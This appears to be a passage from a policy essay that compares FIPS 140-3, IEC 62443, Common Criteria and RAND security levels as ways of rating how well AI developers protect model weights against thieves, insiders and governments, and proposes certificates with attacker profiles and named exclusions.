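Reporting the lowest rating makes sense for model weights, because a thief who can choose between several routes will look for the weakest. But the overall rating depends on which areas the scheme includes. The 11 areas that NIST lists include authentication, software and physical security, but not the trustworthiness of the customer's staff. If the developer in the example bought Level 3 encryption devices, their certificates would not cover whether its researchers can be trusted.

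If a similar scheme for AI developers had an area for insider threats, this developer might score 1 there and therefore 1 overall. The overall score would be a useful warning, but a developer that was weak in every area would get the same one.

### Reporting every rating

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run factories and power plants. Its levels, SL1 to SL4, are separate from RAND's. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which co-develops the series, explains that a level is more precisely a list of seven numbers, one for each basic requirement.

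The developer in the example might receive the following ratings.

| Requirement | What it concerns | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Knowing who or what is using the system | 3 |
| Use control | Limiting what each user may do | 1 |
| System integrity | Preventing unauthorised changes | 4 |
| Data confidentiality | Keeping data secret | 3 |
| Restricted data flow | Limiting where data can go | 4 |
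| Timely response to events | Noticing and handling attacks | 3 |
| Resource availability | Keeping the system running | 3 |

The full result, (3, 1, 4, 3, 4, 3, 3), shows that the weakness is in what authorised users may do. A single number would have been 1 under the lowest-rating rule or 3 as an average.

Separate ratings also let an owner set lower levels for requirements that matter less in a particular part of a system. IEC gives the example of (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) for a part where confidentiality is not a goal. A single level based on the lowest rating would be 1, even though the owner may have chosen that rating deliberately. The standard divides systems into zones, so an AI developer could set a higher target for the servers that hold weights than for its sales office.

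However, the seven ratings separate kinds of defence, not attributes of attackers. *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), a paper from the industrial certification programme ISASecure, summarises the threats each level addresses. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with low resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers those with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 adds attackers with extended resources and high motivation.

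Resources, skill and motivation rise together in these definitions, so a highly skilled hacker with little money fits none of them. Each of the seven ratings has this problem, just as a single scale does.

The ratings would also leave out some insider risks. IEC places personnel measures in a different part of the series, which covers an organisation's security programme. If the developer limited copying to a few people but barely vetted them, its technical ratings could all still look good. Another part of the series combines the technical level with the maturity of the organisation's processes, which would give a fuller picture.

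The standard also allows substitutes for requirements that a system can't meet, which helps owners of old equipment. AI developers might need the same flexibility, since their systems vary widely. The assessor would then have to check that a substitute stops the same attackers as the original requirement. For example, extra monitoring might be an adequate substitute for a permission limit against a careless employee, but not against one who can copy the weights before anyone responds.

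### Adding points

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards and operating systems. Evaluators look for possible attacks and score how hard each one is, giving more points the more time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it requires.

In version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation method, an attack worth 14 to 19 points requires "moderate" attack potential, and one worth 20 to 24 requires "high". The following three hypothetical attacks use the scheme's point values.

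| Factor | Slow attack by ordinary hackers | Fast attack by experts | Attack using inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Several kinds of expert: 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Critical secrets: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
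| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-built tools: 9 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 19 |

The first two attacks get the same total for opposite reasons. A patient state agency with ordinary hackers could carry out the slow attack but perhaps not the fast one, while the reverse would be true of a wealthy group of experts that needed quick results. A customer can learn from the total that both attacks are hard, but not which attacker would find one of them easy.

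The third attack gets 15 of its 19 points for knowledge and opportunity, which some insiders already have. An employee who knows the secrets and works with the system every day faces only 4 points of difficulty, which is in the scheme's lowest band, "basic" (0 to 9 points).

An evaluation may also leave such an employee out. Each product comes with a security target, a document that describes the protection claimed and the conditions assumed. Many security targets assume that administrators are trustworthy. If evaluators assumed this about all the example developer's researchers, they would ignore the third attack, and the system's result would depend on the two attacks worth 22 points. The security target would include this assumption, but a customer who looked only at the result could miss it.

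### The case for a single level

A single level is easy to write into a policy. Google, for example, can say that a model able to replace whole research teams calls for security in line with SL4. If security were instead scored on six attributes, with four possible scores for each, a regulator would have to choose among 4,096 profiles for every dangerous capability, and few legislators or company boards could debate that choice sensibly.

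Common levels also limit how far developers can set their own standards. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. These frameworks are easier to adapt, but organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. RAND considers this acceptable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a breach would affect the wider public.

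Levels let people agree on a minimum. ISASecure argues that industrial components should reach at least Level 2 of IEC 62443, because Level 1 does not address intentional attacks. The component standard has 50 requirements at Level 1 and 93 at Level 2, so a manufacturer can see which 43 it has to add. A rule that every frontier model must have at least SL3 protection would be similarly easy to understand.

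A level that combines measures against several attackers can also stop many teams, even if nobody designed it to. In the earlier example, the team succeeds because the group defeats the interface and the engineer gets past the isolation. If the developer also installs a slow cable and searches everyone who leaves the server room, the team can't use the group's skill or the engineer's permissions to speed up the cable or hide a disk. They would have to wait months or find another accomplice.

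This also helps explain why SL4 protects against teams of attackers better than SL3 does. Expert hackers with an insider's help might remove SL3's software limits on outgoing data, but not SL4's hardware limits.

### The case against a single level

A security level's number alone does not show which attackers the level excludes or how certain its protection is. SL2 does not cover insiders, and the dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard arose partly because readers disagreed about whether cloud staff were insiders. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely" thwart most standard operations by leading state-level institutions and, more cautiously, an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. A developer could meet either definition and still lose its weights to one of the remaining operations.

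Developers may also start to pursue the certificate instead of security. RAND warns that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs. Its experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which mattered most, so a developer that has completed 95 percent of the list can't tell how much protection the missing 5 percent would provide.

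The number of requirements doesn't indicate how strong an attacker a level is meant to stop, either. In the IEC 62443 standard for components, Levels 3 and 4 differ by only six requirements, although Level 3 is meant for attackers with moderate resources and Level 4 for those with extended resources. NIST's retired draft similarly warns that a module can meet the standard for encryption products and still leave data exposed if its owner uses it badly.

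None of these schemes assesses a government's legal power over the people who run a facility. FIPS 140-3 has no area for it, IEC 62443 has no requirement about it, and Common Criteria assigns it no points. Two data centres with identical walls, guards and software, one in Virginia and one in Abu Dhabi, could therefore receive the same level, even though different governments can give orders to their operators. The authorities that approve FIPS 140-3 modules are themselves government bodies, which would make them odd judges of protection against their own governments.

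Most of these objections apply to a security level published on its own. A certificate could state what it excludes, and outside tests could identify a developer that had implemented the required controls without becoming secure. The objection about legal reach is harder to answer, because if the level accounted for governments' legal power over developers, almost every developer would get the lowest rating against its home government.

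### A level with a profile and named exclusions

A certificate could keep a headline level and include more detail beside it. The hypothetical example below is for a developer that can stop expert criminals but not all of its own staff.

| Item | What the certificate states |
|---|---|
| Headline level | SL2; not SL3, because the controls do not stop the 20 employees who can copy the weights |
| What it covers | Finished weights at two named data centres, but no research copies |
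| Technical skill | Expert criminal hackers |
| Resources | Operations costing up to $1 million |
| Existing access | Staff who can use the weights only through restricted interfaces |
| Patience | Up to six months |
| Physical reach | Visitors and cleaners, but not server technicians |
| Legal reach | Not certified; a separate statement lists the countries involved |
| Strongest team tested | Expert hackers with one employee's account and laptop |
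| Expiry | After 12 months or a major change to the systems |

A developer cannot claim a headline security level if it excludes any attacker that level is supposed to stop. SL3 includes insiders, so a developer that excludes 20 of them cannot claim SL3. A customer worried mainly about criminals can still see that the controls against them go well beyond SL2.

The line about teams keeps readers from misinterpreting the profile. The developer with the isolated network and the restricted interface could truthfully report that it stops attackers with a skill of 4 and attackers with an access of 4. A reader might wrongly conclude that it also stops an attacker with both. Separate ratings for each attribute are no better than a single level unless the certificate also lists which combinations the controls withstand.

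The certificate also has to specify where the protection applies. RAND's benchmarks cover five environments: training, research on finished models, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation at another organisation. A developer might protect its training servers well but have much weaker controls at a customer's site.

FIPS 140-3 already works partly this way. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), customers can search for modules by overall level, and each certificate normally links to a longer document about the module's security. The authorities can revoke a certificate if someone discovers a serious flaw, or move it to a historical list after it expires or its encryption methods lose approval. A certificate for weight security would need similar rules, since new attacks can invalidate an old assessment.

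Publishing the profile could help thieves, who could use it to see which attribute to acquire. In the example, they would learn that they should recruit a technician or one of the 20 employees. FIPS 140-3 has a precedent for withholding such details. For modules subject to US arms export rules, the public page gives little beyond the module's type, dates, status, laboratory and overall level. An AI developer could likewise give regulators the full profile and publish a shorter version. That version would still have to name the excluded kinds of attacker, or it would have the same faults as a bare number.

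The choice of assessor matters as much as the format. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists unresolved problems, such as whether private vetting is good enough, and is a useful model for naming exclusions. But it lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit its secure facilities. That person may know the building better than any outsider, but works for a company that wants it to pass. Assessment by outside laboratories and a public authority, as in FIPS 140-3, would give customers more reason to trust the result.

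### What assessors can test

RAND says that judging which real systems meet a given level is challenging and even controversial, but its benchmarks require more demanding tests at each higher level. SL2 requires outside reviews. SL3 adds a well-funded team of elite testers who can see the system's design and code, and who also test the defences against insiders. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to extract the weights, and the company occasionally tests employees' integrity. SL5 adds a search for unknown flaws in crucial software.

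The following table applies such tests to the six attributes. The judgements in the last column are not RAND's.

| Attribute | Evidence an assessor would need | How far tests can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Attacks by experts who have the design and code, with each layer tested separately | Well, up to the testers' own skill |
| Resources | The cost and time of each successful test, and estimates for larger operations | Partly, because nobody will fund a test on the scale of the largest state operations |
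| Existing access | A list of who can reach each copy, and attempts to steal a dummy file from each type of account | Well for permissions, poorly for whether someone would accept a bribe |
| Patience | Measured limits on outgoing data, old logs, and harmless test programs left hidden for months | Well for data limits, partly for detection |
| Physical reach | Attempts to enter buildings, plant devices and open protected hardware | Well |
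| Legal reach | The location and owner of every copy, key and supplier, with legal advice for each country | Hardly at all |

Physical tests are among the easiest to repeat. NIST's manual suggests tools for FIPS 140-3 laboratories such as utility knives, dentists' picks, a hammer, chisels and a heat gun. Testers can record whether a device resisted a particular tool, and another laboratory can check the result. A similar test of an AI server would have to include the cheap equipment researchers have used to attack memory encryption.

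Tests of skill and resources become very expensive against stronger attackers. Suppose an assessor wants to show that an operation has less than a 20 percent chance of success, the top of RAND's lowest band. If the true chance were 20 percent, 14 independent attempts would all fail about 4 percent of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044), so 14 straight failures would be good evidence that the chance is lower. At the full budget for each category, those attempts would cost $14 million for OC3, $140 million for OC4 and $14 billion for OC5. The OC5 testers would also need methods years ahead of public knowledge. An SL5 certificate would therefore have to rely mostly on analysis and expert judgement.

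Assessors can reduce the cost by assuming that the attacker has already completed the early steps. For example, they might give testers control of a server inside the isolated network and see whether the testers can get a dummy file out. This shows whether the last defences hold when the others have failed, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to break in.

The same approach makes it fairly easy to test the controls against the team of criminals and an engineer. The developer gives expert testers a junior engineer's account, laptop, building pass and knowledge of the system. If the testers cannot steal the dummy file, the controls have passed a much harder test than separate attacks by an outsider and an unskilled employee. To test the two-person rule too, the developer can give the testers a second employee's account.

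Testing whether a real employee would help an attacker is much harder. A company can offer employees fake bribes and count how many report them, but employees may recognise the test, and the company can learn little from a small offer about how they would respond to a threat against their family. Frequent tests could also make staff distrust the security team, whose help they would need if someone threatened them.

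An assessor can evaluate legal reach mostly from documents, by tracing every copy of the weights and every key, identifying which governments could give orders to the people who control them, and checking whether those people could technically comply. A drill with a fake order can show whether staff send it to the legal team and check whether it is genuine, but not what the company would do if a valid order came and its executives faced prison for refusing.
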